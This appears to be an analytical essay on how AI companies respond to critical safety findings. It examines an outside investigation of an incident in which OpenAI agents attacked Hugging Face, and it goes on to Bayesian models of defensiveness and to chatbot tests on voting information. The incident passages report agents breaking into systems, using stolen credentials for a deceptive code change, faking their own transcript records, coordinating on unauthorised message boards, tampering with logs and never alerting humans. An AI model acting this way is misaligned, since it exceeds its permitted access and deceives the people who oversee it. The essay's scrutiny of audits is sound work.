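OpenAI requested the question about the test, and the answer was informative. The test's builders estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The terms let the investigators examine the test, which outsiders had built, as a cause of the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's own training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the investigators could not pursue this.

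OpenAI did discuss training in its own report on the incident, admitting that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). However, the investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the investigators read came from 7 July or later. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the system behind the message board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators' own data supported the end date, but they had no mandate to check the start date. The period excluded the agents' use of other unauthorised message boards since May, and their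 intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The dates affected even the questions that were in scope. The investigators wanted to know whether agents had tampered with the records, and up to 13 July they saw only failed attempts to edit or delete past entries. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the computers that ran the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until the next day. The investigators had no records of what agents did in between. They thought important changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.

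Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, reports that other researchers, whom OpenAI had not invited and whom nobody had told which week to study, found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts were written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, some of this activity came before the week from which the investigators had data.

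### How two more visits changed the findings

The investigators were originally scheduled to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, but the full contents of the message board arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

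The investigators then proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial time, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to continue with the roughly 285 transcripts they had. To find out how much was missing, the investigators sampled messages from the board at random. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August to study a fuller set.

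The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection, although six matches were less certain. They also found that agents had faked parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, but a report based on the planned two days would probably not have mentioned them.

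This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that only wanted a favourable report would be unlikely to have confirmed that its investigators were missing most of the evidence and then supplied it. But the investigators could not have insisted on either return visit, so an important finding depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite them back.

The outside investigators never got access to the main model, which was an internal research model and accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company's systems, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same again.

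The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted investigators to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and got nearly complete transcripts for the chosen period, but they could not run the main model or investigate its training. METR had also said that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, so six days was not an unreasonable start.

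The shortage of time also weakened the analysis. AI agents did much of it, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

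### Money, redactions and edits

The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out this general policy of refusing compensation but accepting access and computing credits. The investigators did not profit from the credits, which funded their work, but the arrangement gave OpenAI control over the pace of that work. OpenAI used this control helpfully, allowing the investigators to process ten times as much text per minute.

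OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

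On the first page the authors state that, except where they explicitly note it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is more credible from them than it would be from OpenAI, because they had read unredacted transcripts on the company's premises and knew what it had removed. Readers can't see the redacted details, but someone outside the company knows them and can say whether they matter. Nobody outside can do this when the terms exclude a whole subject.

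The statement does not cover the rest of the editing. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the authors changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They also say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the count of 96 faked transcripts, but less reason to rely on the report's praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

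Most of the redactions had plausible reasons. Details of a training method are valuable to competitors, and the transcripts named outside services whose connection to the incident was not yet public. Protecting trade secrets justifies keeping a training method out of a published report, but it is a weaker reason to keep it from investigators who have signed a confidentiality agreement. It also does not explain why the investigators could not ask whether similar incidents had happened before. Limited staff time might explain that, since OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, but it would only justify postponing the question.

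### Whether the investigation was independent

Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, said that OpenAI "dictated the terms of the audit". He asked the company whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained of "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access". Both wanted to know about events outside the chosen dates.

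The investigators defend the exercise. Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI "very forthcoming" and think it is valuable for a company to bring in outsiders while it is still working out what happened. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) thanks OpenAI for an "excellent precedent" but also lists the subjects the agreement excluded.

The critics' letters are evidence that the investigators did not write to please OpenAI. Casar uses their findings against the company, including the number of agents, the faked records and the fact that no agent alerted a human. The investigators seem to have been largely independent in how they interpreted the evidence, but OpenAI decided which events they would interpret. Even if accurate, their account of that week in July reveals very little about May.

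### OpenAI's approval of METR's earlier reports

METR had previously tested new models under OpenAI's right of approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves outside evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and gives METR's report on GPT-5 as an example. Lucas Sato of METR said that the report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

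OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which give it more power than it seems to have used. Evaluators need written approval before publishing any research from the work. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself, so an evaluator could find a dangerous fault in an unreleased model and have no right to tell the public about the fault or the clause that kept it secret. OpenAI's agreement to let the Hugging Face investigators describe their terms was an improvement on these contracts.

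METR disclosed in November 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR (2026) repeated the disclosure in June with its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and gave more detail. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material, not judge METR's conclusions about risk, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, likewise denies that METR had claimed to audit anyone.

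METR's position is reasonable, because companies will not share secrets with people who might publish them by accident, and informal arrangements let both sides learn what works. But an informal understanding is weakest when a finding is most damaging, since the company then has the most reason to use its legal right. OpenAI's stated purpose also includes factual accuracy, which is not in METR's account of the understanding. If a company may reject what it considers inaccurate, it can reject a finding it disputes.

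The June evaluation also shows how much outsiders depend on what a company discloses. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour by its models and that the company had shared the incidents, but it warned that only deep access to internal systems could establish whether models were learning to evade the monitoring. The next month, according to Forlini, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the cybersecurity test, and the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week late.

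### Proposed standards for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes terms that would give a company much less control over an investigation. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making. They would set their own test criteria and could change the scope as new issues emerged. Under these terms, the Hugging Face investigators could have followed the message boards back to May without asking OpenAI to redefine the incident.

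To protect independence under the proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Standard terms would stop a company from choosing an auditor for its leniency. The proposal also urges work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. METR removes one source of dependence by refusing payment, but it still needs companies to invite it back.

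The proposal allows for the need to keep much of the evidence secret. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises. The public could receive a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full one. If OpenAI's board and a regulator had been entitled to the unredacted Hugging Face report, OpenAI could have protected its secrets without being the only judge of what to remove.

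*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the first level, described in the paper as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the technology for the top two levels does not exist yet. The Hugging Face investigation does not fit neatly into this scale, because the investigators had unusually deep access to one week's records but could see almost nothing of the company as a whole.

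Three of the paper's many authors work at METR. They helped write a proposal for stronger terms than METR has accepted in practice. The two positions are consistent if weak terms are better than no access, but companies may treat the weak terms as sufficient, and no outside evaluator has much power to stop them.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

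OpenAI says all three dismissed researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust but did not publish the specific violations.

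The researchers say OpenAI punished them for safety work. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave, verbally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when Wang asked. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

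Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have broken an information rule while doing safety work, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly because the work was inconvenient. To judge between them, an outsider would need the rules in force at the time, the messages to METR, and examples of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff in other departments. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish an employee's disciplinary record. But without that evidence, the timing and Korbak's role justify asking questions but aren't enough to conclude that OpenAI retaliated.

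If Korbak's account is right, company staff who deal with evaluators may be in a similar position to the hospital complaint handlers, who lacked the power to change the service. An evaluator's contact might lack clear authority to disclose what the evaluator needs. Sharing too little obstructs the investigation, but the contact may lose their job for sharing too much.

The Hugging Face report gives little sign of this. Wijk and colleagues describe the OpenAI researchers they met as forthcoming and collaborative, and one helped them examine entries from the message board's storage system that were missing from their dataset. Korbak also spoke out, although only after losing the job. No hospital employee spoke out in the replies that Gillespie and Reader studied. Nobody knows how much say such contacts have over an investigation's scope, whether they have clear rules about what to share, or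 whether the dismissals have made others more cautious. Interviews with contacts at several companies could answer these questions, if the companies let them talk.

### Rayner's four strategies

The anthropologist Steve Rayner offered another way to classify how organisations deal with what he called uncomfortable knowledge. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, summarises Rayner's four strategies in increasing order of sophistication:

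- Denial is a refusal to acknowledge or engage with the information.
- Dismissal acknowledges that the information exists but rejects it as faulty or irrelevant.
- Diversion sets up an activity that draws attention away from the issue.
- Displacement engages with the issue but manages a representation of the problem in place of the problem itself.

Denial and diversion overlap with Gillespie's avoiding, and dismissal overlaps with delegitimising. Displacement has no obvious counterpart in Gillespie's model. It might occur if the coding assistant's maker set a target for closing reports of leaks within a week. Its staff could meet the target by closing reports faster while the assistant went on leaking files.

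Flyvbjerg applies the scheme to the American Planning Association. In 2002 its journal accepted a study, co-written by Flyvbjerg, that found planners' cost estimates for 258 transport projects systematically misleading. The association's press officer planned a large publicity campaign, then cancelled it on orders from superiors. The association told the journal to refer reporters' enquiries to association staff, who wanted to talk to reporters before giving them the study. It later posted a comment warning of the danger of being "overly analytical". Flyvbjerg calls the cancellation denial and the comment diversion, although the comment looks at least as much like dismissal. Flyvbjerg was a party to the quarrel, and the press officer later said that the study simply did not need the association's help.

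The attempt to control reporters' access is closer to the terms of an outside investigation than any tactic in Gillespie's model is. It failed because the researchers owned their study and sent it to newspapers themselves. METR cannot send newspapers confidential evidence from OpenAI.

Displacement helps describe one risk of invited investigations. Casar had asked OpenAI to release its logs. According to Casar, the company responded by pointing to the METR and Redwood investigation, its own publications, and technical reports from other companies. Casar replied that several questions remained open, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The investigation's agreed scope had kept the investigators from answering the second question, and its dates would have prevented a full answer to the first.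 A company that answers broad questions with a narrow report is managing how the problem is represented, even if every sentence in the report is true.

But displacement also requires the company to neglect the problem. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring and isolated its test systems more strictly. If it has, it addressed the problem as well as the report, so the term does not apply to its response as a whole.

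Displacement also requires the organisation to know about a problem already. Access terms can prevent it from discovering one, and neither Rayner's scheme nor Gillespie's has a category for that. The coding company that supplied its own web pages for the second test may sincerely believe that its assistant no longer leaks files.

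## Why a reply's wording cannot show that it is defensive

Whether a finding is true is a separate question from whether the reply to it is defensive. A company may answer a critic badly even if it sincerely believes its product is safe, or be right despite caring only about sales. The table illustrates the four combinations with the invented report that a coding assistant leaked private files in 30 of 200 trials.

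| | Defensive reply | Sound objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding is right** | The assistant leaks private files. The company says that a competitor funds the university team. | The assistant leaks private files. The company shows that the team used a setting few customers choose, but a rerun on the usual setting finds leaks too. |
| **Finding is wrong** | The team mistook public files for private ones. The company does not look into it and says that no serious engineer would believe the report. | The team mistook public files for private ones. The company publishes access records that show the mistake. |

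A company that raises a sound objection to a true finding has done nothing wrong, because it gave a reason that others could check, even though the reason turned out not to matter. The company that insults the team over a false finding is right to reject the report, but nobody learns why the report was wrong, so the team may make the same mistake again. The company that publishes its access records wants them to clear the assistant, which is a reason to check them. If the records are genuine, though, the objection is correct.

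Outsiders often cannot tell whether a critical safety finding is right, and calling the company's reply defensive does not settle the question. In the dispute with The Midas Project, for example, even OpenAI had no definitive way to measure its model's autonomy.

### How honest people can disagree about the same test

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how two honest parties can draw opposite conclusions from one result. It uses odds, so a 75% chance becomes odds of 3 to 1:

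posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a test flags 90% of assistants that have a flaw and 30% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The company has tested its assistant for months and thinks there is a 20% chance of a flaw, which is odds of 1 to 4. After the flag, its odds should be 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. An outsider who started at 50% should now have odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

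The company still thinks the assistant is probably sound, the outsider thinks it is probably flawed, and neither has reasoned incorrectly. More tests would bring their estimates closer. After three flags from independent tests, the company should put the chance of a flaw at 87% and the outsider should put it at 96%. But Bayes' rule does not determine the company's starting estimate. Its 20% is reasonable if it comes from careful testing, but not if it comes from the company's own advertising.

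In this example, both parties moved towards believing in the flaw. Sometimes people with opposing views see the same evidence and each become surer of their own view. Psychologists call this belief polarisation and have often treated it as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that it can be consistent with Bayes' rule. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction. But they can move apart if the meaning of the evidence depends on a third factor they disagree about.

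Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

They also reinterpret a well-known experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their existing views. In one possible explanation, each reader thinks that most experts disagree with them. Each also assumes that studies usually get the right answer if the experts are right, but are no better than a coin toss if the experts are wrong, because researchers' biases distort them. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest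 that the experts are wrong, which makes both readers more confident in their own views. With the probabilities in the paper's example, a supporter who was 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime becomes about 88% sure, and an opponent who thought there was a 20% chance that it does lowers that estimate to about 12%.

The same could happen with AI. A company may think most testers expect AI systems to be unsafe, while a campaign group thinks most expect them to be safe. If one laboratory finds leaks and another finds none, the company and the group could both become more confident in their existing views.

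In another experiment that Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that was safely contained, and both sides became more certain of their views. The supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant contains them, while the opponents may have seen any breakdown as a sign of danger. If a filter blocks the coding assistant's attempt to send out a private file, the company and the university team could disagree for the same reason.

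Jern and colleagues claim only that the results do not prove people in these experiments irrational, not that they actually reasoned this way. In simulations that randomly varied the probabilities in three kinds of situation that allow rational divergence, it occurred in only about 5–12% of trials.

This defence also has a limit. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, polarisation that people can predict must be irrational, whatever their background beliefs. This follows from what Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, calls the martingale property, which requires a person's present belief to equal the average of their possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is.

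The company that starts at 20% should expect a flag 42% of the time, counting both real flaws and false alarms. A flag would raise its estimate to 43% and a clean result would lower it to 3%, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, is 20%. So if the company would treat a clean result as reassuring, it has to treat a flag as bad news. A company that knows beforehand that it will dismiss any flag but accept a clean result is breaking the rule. Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, but has to reject the standard assumptions to do so.

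### Closer scrutiny of bad news

People also tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment, published in 1992, in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, but some people believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. Those who took it as bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

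Psychologists call this motivated scepticism, but a wish to be healthy may not be the only explanation, because people who feel well have some reason to doubt a test that says they are ill. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine evidence. An engineer who has watched the coding assistant handle thousands of files safely would probably want to double-check a report of 30 leaks, even with nothing to gain from the answer.

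However, checking only the bad results makes a company more likely to miss real flaws. Suppose it repeats every test that flags a flaw, and accepts the flaw only if the second test flags it too. With the same test as before, and independent runs, the false alarm rate falls from 30% to 9%, but the share of real flaws it misses rises from 10% to 19%. Each repeat is easy to justify, and the engineers may not be trying to hide anything. When a second test comes back clean, the company can truthfully reply that it could not reproduce the finding. A reader would not learn from this reply that the company never repeats a test that its assistant passes.

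Motives can be hard to detect even when they affect reasoning. According to *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them. An engineer who wants a finding to be wrong will therefore look for a plausible fault in the test. If the test has one, the objection may be identical to one a neutral expert would write.

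Outsiders can still consider what a company would like to be true. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire who sincerely believes, on the basis of fairly sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. The belief suits the billionaire so well that self-interest has quite likely influenced the reasoning. Worsnip argues that this likely influence should lower the billionaire's own confidence in the belief, and that other people can point it out without committing a fallacy. The billionaire's sincerity is only weak evidence against it, because people can rarely detect motivated reasoning in themselves.

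By this argument, a company that finds fault with every unfavourable test should trust its own judgement less, and so should a campaign group whose tests always support its campaign, but the billionaire and the coal company director may still be right.

### What the reply reveals about the company

A reader can also use Bayes' rule to judge how likely it is that a company is being defensive. Here, a defensive company is one that would have objected to any unfavourable result, and a sincere company is one that objects because it believes it has found a real fault in the test. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the reader starts by thinking the two kinds of company equally likely.

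| What the company does | Defensive companies that would do this | Sincere companies that would do this | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "Your test setup was unrepresentative" | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Says this, then refuses a rerun on its preferred setup | 70% | 10% | 7 | 91% |
| Says this, then helps with the rerun | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 33% |

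In the last two rows, the percentages and likelihood ratios are for the refusal or the help alone. The final column also accounts for the company's original statement.

The statement raises the chance of defensiveness only from 50% to 60%, because test setups often are unrepresentative and many sincere companies would say the same thing. What the company does next is much stronger evidence. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the company refuses the rerun, those odds are multiplied by 7 to give 10.5 to 1, or 91%. If it helps, they are divided by 3 to give 1 to 2, or 33%, which is lower than the reader's estimate before the company replied.

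The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who first saw a 20% chance that the company was defensive should raise that to 72% after the refusal, which leaves considerable room for doubt.

The calculation also assumes that a company's statement and its later behaviour are independent once we know whether the company is defensive, but they may not be. Some companies' lawyers might approve only stock objections and also forbid outside reruns, whatever the engineers think of the test. Sincere companies that use the stock phrase would then refuse reruns more often than other sincere companies. If 30% of them would refuse, instead of 10%, the probability that the company is defensive would be 78%, not 91%.

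Even if the company is defensive, the finding may be wrong. A company that would object to any unfavourable result objects to true and false findings alike, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1. The outsider who was 75% sure of the flaw after the test should stay at 75%. Learning that the company is defensive is a reason to disregard its objection, but not to be more confident in the finding than before the company objected. The refusal of a rerun may be weak evidence of the flaw, because a company that has privately seen the assistant leak files has an extra reason to refuse.

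### Whether anything could count against the model

A reader who distrusts AI companies can use Gillespie's model to find a tactic in almost any reply short of complete agreement. To this reader, a company that says nothing is ignoring the finding, and one that contradicts it is denying it. If the company asks who paid for the test, it is distrusting the critic. If it admits the flaw and explains the cause, it is rationalising, and if it announces a repair, it is placing the problem in the past. If it says it is not being defensive, that sounds like denying too.

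In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) draws on work with the philosopher Johan Braeckman to examine how pseudosciences protect themselves from criticism in a similar way. They distinguish between immunising strategies and epistemic defence mechanisms. Both protect a theory from contrary evidence, but the theory's supporters bring in an immunising strategy from outside, whereas an epistemic defence mechanism is part of the theory.

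Boudry and Braeckman give the example of Freud's answer to critics of psychoanalysis. Freud said that critics, like everyone else, had repressed wishes, and that their arguments were resistance to having those wishes exposed. A psychoanalyst could therefore dismiss any objection, however reasonable, and even treat it as support for the theory. Boudry and Braeckman consider this a defence mechanism built into the theory, because if Freud's account of the mind were true, people would resist it in this way.

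Gillespie's model is less vulnerable, because it does not trace objections to hidden wishes or count a reasoned rebuttal as denying. But a critic could use the idea that vigilant audiences push speakers towards subtler tactics much as Freud used his answer, by treating both insults and polite technical replies as evidence of defensiveness.

Another difficulty is that "defensive" has two meanings. Yap and Ichikawa (2022), in *Defensiveness and Identity*, define defensive strategies by their function, which is to protect someone's views or self-image from a real or perceived attack. Like Gillespie's, their definition sets private feelings aside. It also allows that someone who correctly recognises an unfair attack may be right to be defensive. They think even justified defensiveness has drawbacks, because it can shut down useful conversations, and people who often have to fend off unfair attacks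 may start treating fair criticism the same way. A company that receives many bad reports could easily develop this habit.

On this definition, even a good argument can serve a defensive purpose. Yap and Ichikawa quote a letter to the writer bell hooks from a former classmate, who had noticed that she usually contradicted whatever hooks said. The classmate thought her reasoning had been that "if I could prove you wrong about one thing", hooks might not be right about anything. Some of her objections may well have been correct. Nobody could have identified their purpose from the wording of any single objection, and the classmate herself recognised it only after a while.

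In everyday speech, however, calling a reply defensive usually suggests that the critic has a point. Someone might call the coding company's reply defensive and let readers conclude that the assistant leaks files. If challenged, they could say they were only describing the reply's function. Boudry and Braeckman describe a similar manoeuvre, in which people make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and later return to the bold one.

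Boudry and Braeckman mention a water diviner who did not count failures because "the powers aren't working at that time". Companies can protect their claims in a similar way. Suppose the coding company says that its assistant never leaks files in normal use, and after each leak says that the conditions were not normal. If the company decides what counts as normal use only after seeing the results, no test can show that its claim is false.

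Evidence can count against Gillespie's model. The list of tactics is a classification, so it should be judged on whether it is reliable and useful. Gillespie and Reader dropped rationalising because it was unreliable, although keeping it would have let them label many more replies defensive. Their predictions could fail too. For example, psychologising and closing showed no link with less organisational learning.

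The danger is greater when someone applies the model informally to a company they already distrust. Researchers who code AI companies' replies could reduce this danger by including a category for sound objections and deciding what belongs there before they read the replies. They would also need evidence from outside the reply, such as the test logs or the result of a rerun.

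## Tests that separate a defensive reply from a sound objection

Readers who want to judge a single reply can ask five questions about it:

1. Does it name a specific error?
2. Can outsiders check what it says?
3. Would the company apply the same standard to a flattering result?
4. Does it say what evidence would change the company's mind?
5. Do the company's public words match what it knew internally at the time?

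By definition, a sound objection passes the checking and same-standard tests. The other three tests provide useful evidence when a reader cannot tell whether an objection passes those two.

### What to look for, and how each test can mislead

A sound objection should tell readers which part of the study to correct, as in "Ten of the 30 files were already public", and how much the correction changes the result. Capable engineers could list a dozen mistakes in most large studies without affecting the main finding. In the first few days, a company's reply may be vague simply because the evaluator has not yet shared its prompts.

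Anyone with an account can test a company's claim about its public chatbot, but checking a claim about internal monitoring requires the company's records. The company may withhold those records because they contain customers' conversations or details that would help an attacker, so its claim may be true even if outsiders can't check it. Readers can also mistakenly believe a claim because outsiders could check it, even though nobody has.

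The best evidence about a company's standards is how it treated earlier favourable findings that had the same weakness. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes Google criticising a test on which it had done well. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods. Google said its products "performed well in this study" but disagreed with the methodology, because many of the "failed" responses had offered useful context and links. It also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

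The complaint about unusual questions is even-handed, because it applies to the successes as much as the failures. The complaint about links looks more one-sided. If a useful link can make up for a failed answer, a misleading link should count against a successful one, but Google, as NPR quoted it, did not ask for those answers to be marked down. The same-standard test can also be unfair to a company that has improved its standards since it last announced good news.

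A company that says in advance what evidence would change its mind will find it harder to invent a new objection later. The maker of the hypothetical coding assistant might promise to accept the university team's finding if a rerun on default settings produces more than two leaks in 200 trials. A company can abuse this test by demanding evidence that nobody could obtain. If a published reply doesn't say what would change the company's mind, that is only weak evidence of defensiveness, because a journalist may have printed just two sentences of a longer statement.

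Evidence of what a company knew usually comes from lawsuits, leaks, investigations or its own later announcements. A mismatch between what it knew and what it said can be damning, as it was for the tobacco company that hid evidence of harm while asking for more proof. But people in a large company know different things, and the press officer may never have seen an engineer's worried email. The documents that become public also tend to be the embarrassing ones. For most replies, outsiders have no internal documents and should leave open whether the reply matched what the company knew.

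The answers should not be added up into a score. If a company publishes genuine access records showing that all 30 files were public, the finding is wrong, even if the company would have kept quiet about a similar mistake in its favour.

### Seven chatbots and the voting deadlines

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* on 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections.

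Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR article, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October data were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one answer about a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

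Some of the companies' replies concern a separate test that NPR ran itself, on whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", referring to how NPR's reporters got past most refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. That figure has no bearing on deadlines. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put conversations about elections or voting at 0.51%, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put them at more than 5% on Election Day.

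Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman responded to the voting-logistics results by saying that IFPG had done part of its research through Claude's developer API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions".

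Anthropic's objection is plausible. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) raised the same problem with their own study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, which tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They tested five of the models through APIs, which they warned may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer products. In an earlier case, AlgorithmWatch found that Google's Gemini gave inaccurate answers to between 45% and 60% of questions about German state elections through the API. In a browser, Gemini blocked election questions so effectively that ordinary users should not have seen those answers.

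But the API cannot fully explain weak results. In the June test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%, both through the same API service. The gap could still be smaller in the consumer products if Claude relies more heavily than GPT-5.5 on safeguards that the API lacks. In October, Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that Claude named the wrong congressional district for more than one in five addresses. Anthropic's reply, as quoted there, listed its election safeguards and did not mention the API.

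The objection also affects only part of IFPG's finding. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, leaving Claude out would lower the overall error rate from 13.9% to about 11%.

The table applies the five tests to both companies' replies and to IFPG's answer to Anthropic, since critics should meet the same standard.

| Test | Anthropic's objection | IFPG's answer | Microsoft's reply |
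|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific error | Partly: it identifies the API, but no missing safeguard or affected answer | Yes: it addresses the API directly | No: it does not say what was wrong with Copilot |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes at the time, by asking the same questions on the web | Only if IFPG releases the comparison | No: it gives no date, measure or description of the change |
| Same standard for a flattering result | Partly | Cannot be judged | Does not apply, because it disputes nothing |
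| Says what would change its mind | No | No | Does not apply |
| Matches internal knowledge | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |

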